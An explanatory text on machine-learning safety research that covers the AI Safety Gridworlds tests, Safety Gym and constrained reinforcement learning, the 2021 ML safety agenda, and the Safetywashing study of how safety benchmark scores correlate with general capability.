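In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built a set of tests in which an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. In the test of distribution shift, the agent had to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for every step. After a million training steps, the researchers moved the bridge up or down by one square. Two standard agents then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out. They had trained on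 a single map, where memorizing a route worked as well as watching for lava.

In the test of safe exploration, a robot had to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. Both agents received their distance from the water at every step, but learned to reach the goal only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. This is unsurprising, because neither algorithm could use the distance as a safety limit. Leike and colleagues describe such environments as minimal checks, since a method that is unsafe on a small grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world.

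### Safety Gym

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a more demanding benchmark that uses simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 main environments, in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every attempt, so the robot cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

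The paper proposes to treat safety as a limit that is separate from the task:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Every step with an unsafe event, such as touching a vase, has a cost of 1, and the designer chooses the cost limit, d. Many earlier systems instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent stays unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With Lagrangian methods, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, because the method adjusts it during training and raises it while the agent's cost is above d.

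The table compares these methods with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update. All values are relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Rate of unsafe events during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
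| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the limit, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the reward and still had about a quarter as many unsafe events during training as ordinary PPO. Such an agent learns what to avoid largely by running into it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning this way in a house would break many vases before it learned to avoid them.

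Some safety researchers objected that constraints only move the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify the costs correctly. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent could learn the costs from human feedback, as it can learn a reward. They also expected costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a robot should not hit people no matter what it is building. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

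### The 2021 agenda

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues published a revised list five years after the original, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new list has four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (noticing hazards), alignment (giving systems the right objectives and pursuing them safely) and systemic safety (reducing dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks).

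Hendrycks and colleagues separated the two demands that the 2016 paper had made under distribution shift. They placed performing well on new data under robustness, and recognizing unfamiliar inputs and calibrating confidence under monitoring. They also added adversarial examples, and urged researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes, because someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can also rotate it or distort it visibly.

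Safe exploration no longer had its own heading, but parts of it remained under alignment, in proposals for agents that act cautiously and prefer actions they can undo.

### Safety work or ordinary progress

Including robustness in a safety agenda raised the question of whether it needed special attention, since companies already want their products to work in fog or at a new hospital. Leike and colleagues similarly argued that an agent usually earns more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to improve, but that it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They therefore suggested that safety research give priority to faulty objectives.

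Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such incentives are too weak for rare events. A self-driving car may see a stop sign printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, and should ignore it. Few of these cases appear in an ordinary test, so handling them correctly hardly raises the score. They also warn that competition can lead companies to cut corners, and give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

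The lava test supports this side of the dispute. The reward function was correct, but the bridge never moved during training, so the agents gained nothing by learning to cope with a moved bridge. An incentive to be robust works only if the relevant conditions occur while the system is learning or its developers expect them.

### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to answer the question with measurements. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as a single number can, about 71%. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability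 score.

A rank correlation of 100% means that both measures rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The average correlation between the ordinary tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | Kind of model | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A, naturally difficult photographs | Image | 97.9% |
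| ANLI, sentences chosen to fool older models | Language | 81.5% |
| PGD attack on ImageNet pictures | Image | −41.8% |
| Three sets of prompts meant to get past a model's refusals | Language | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Calibration error | Image and language | 15.2% and 20.1% |
| Three main tests of social bias | Language | −37.3% to 33.2% |

ImageNet-A and ANLI are static tests, with fixed sets of examples. Their makers chose examples that fooled the models of the time, but for later models these are mostly hard examples. A PGD attack is dynamic because it calculates new changes to the input for each network tested. This may explain why the two kinds of test give such different results, although both are described as tests of adversarial robustness.

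For calibration, the result depends on the formula. The Brier score had a correlation of more than 95% with accuracy, because it mixes the two. For a group of predictions with the same confidence c and accuracy a, the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

where the left term measures calibration and the right term shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a model is always 90% confident and is right 80% of the time. It scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the overconfident model wins. The correlations in the table are for an error measure that leaves out the right term.

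Bias tests also vary. Two other tests, outside the study's main set, had correlations of about 76%. All of these tests concern language models, so they provide little evidence about the face classifiers in the Gender Shades audit.

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked general capability. They call presenting general progress as safety progress "safetywashing", and recommend that makers of new safety tests report how closely scores on them correlate with general capability. A benchmark can also correct for capability, as the relative corruption error on ImageNet-C does, but Ren and colleagues note that later research on corrupted images moved away from such corrections.

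The study's findings fit the history of image classifiers fairly well. Until about 2020, the dependable way to improve a classifier's performance on new photographs was to raise its overall accuracy. Making it resist deliberate attacks required special training, which usually lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. Research on natural distribution shift therefore overlaps heavily with capability research, much more than research on attacks and calibration does.

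A high correlation does not mean that general progress will solve the problem soon. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of difficult pictures right, the correlation is 100%, yet the best model fails on half of the pictures. A hospital or car maker that wants to use the system now cannot wait for general progress.

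The choice of models also matters. The chat models ranged from very small to very large, which makes it easier for a common trend to show up. The PGD result comes from 63 adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks fail almost completely under PGD attacks, so comparing them would reveal little.

### Learning outside the simulator

Ray and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to move out of simulators because simulators cannot reproduce everything that matters, such as how people interact with AI. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), mentions robotics and internet-based tasks among the settings where algorithms would need to be safe while they learn.

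Some of the safety requirements that Ray and colleagues list don't involve robots. A question-answering system should not mislead people about medical emergencies, and a recommender system should not show them psychologically harmful or extremist content. Such harm is harder to count than broken vases, so it would be harder to write a cost function for it.
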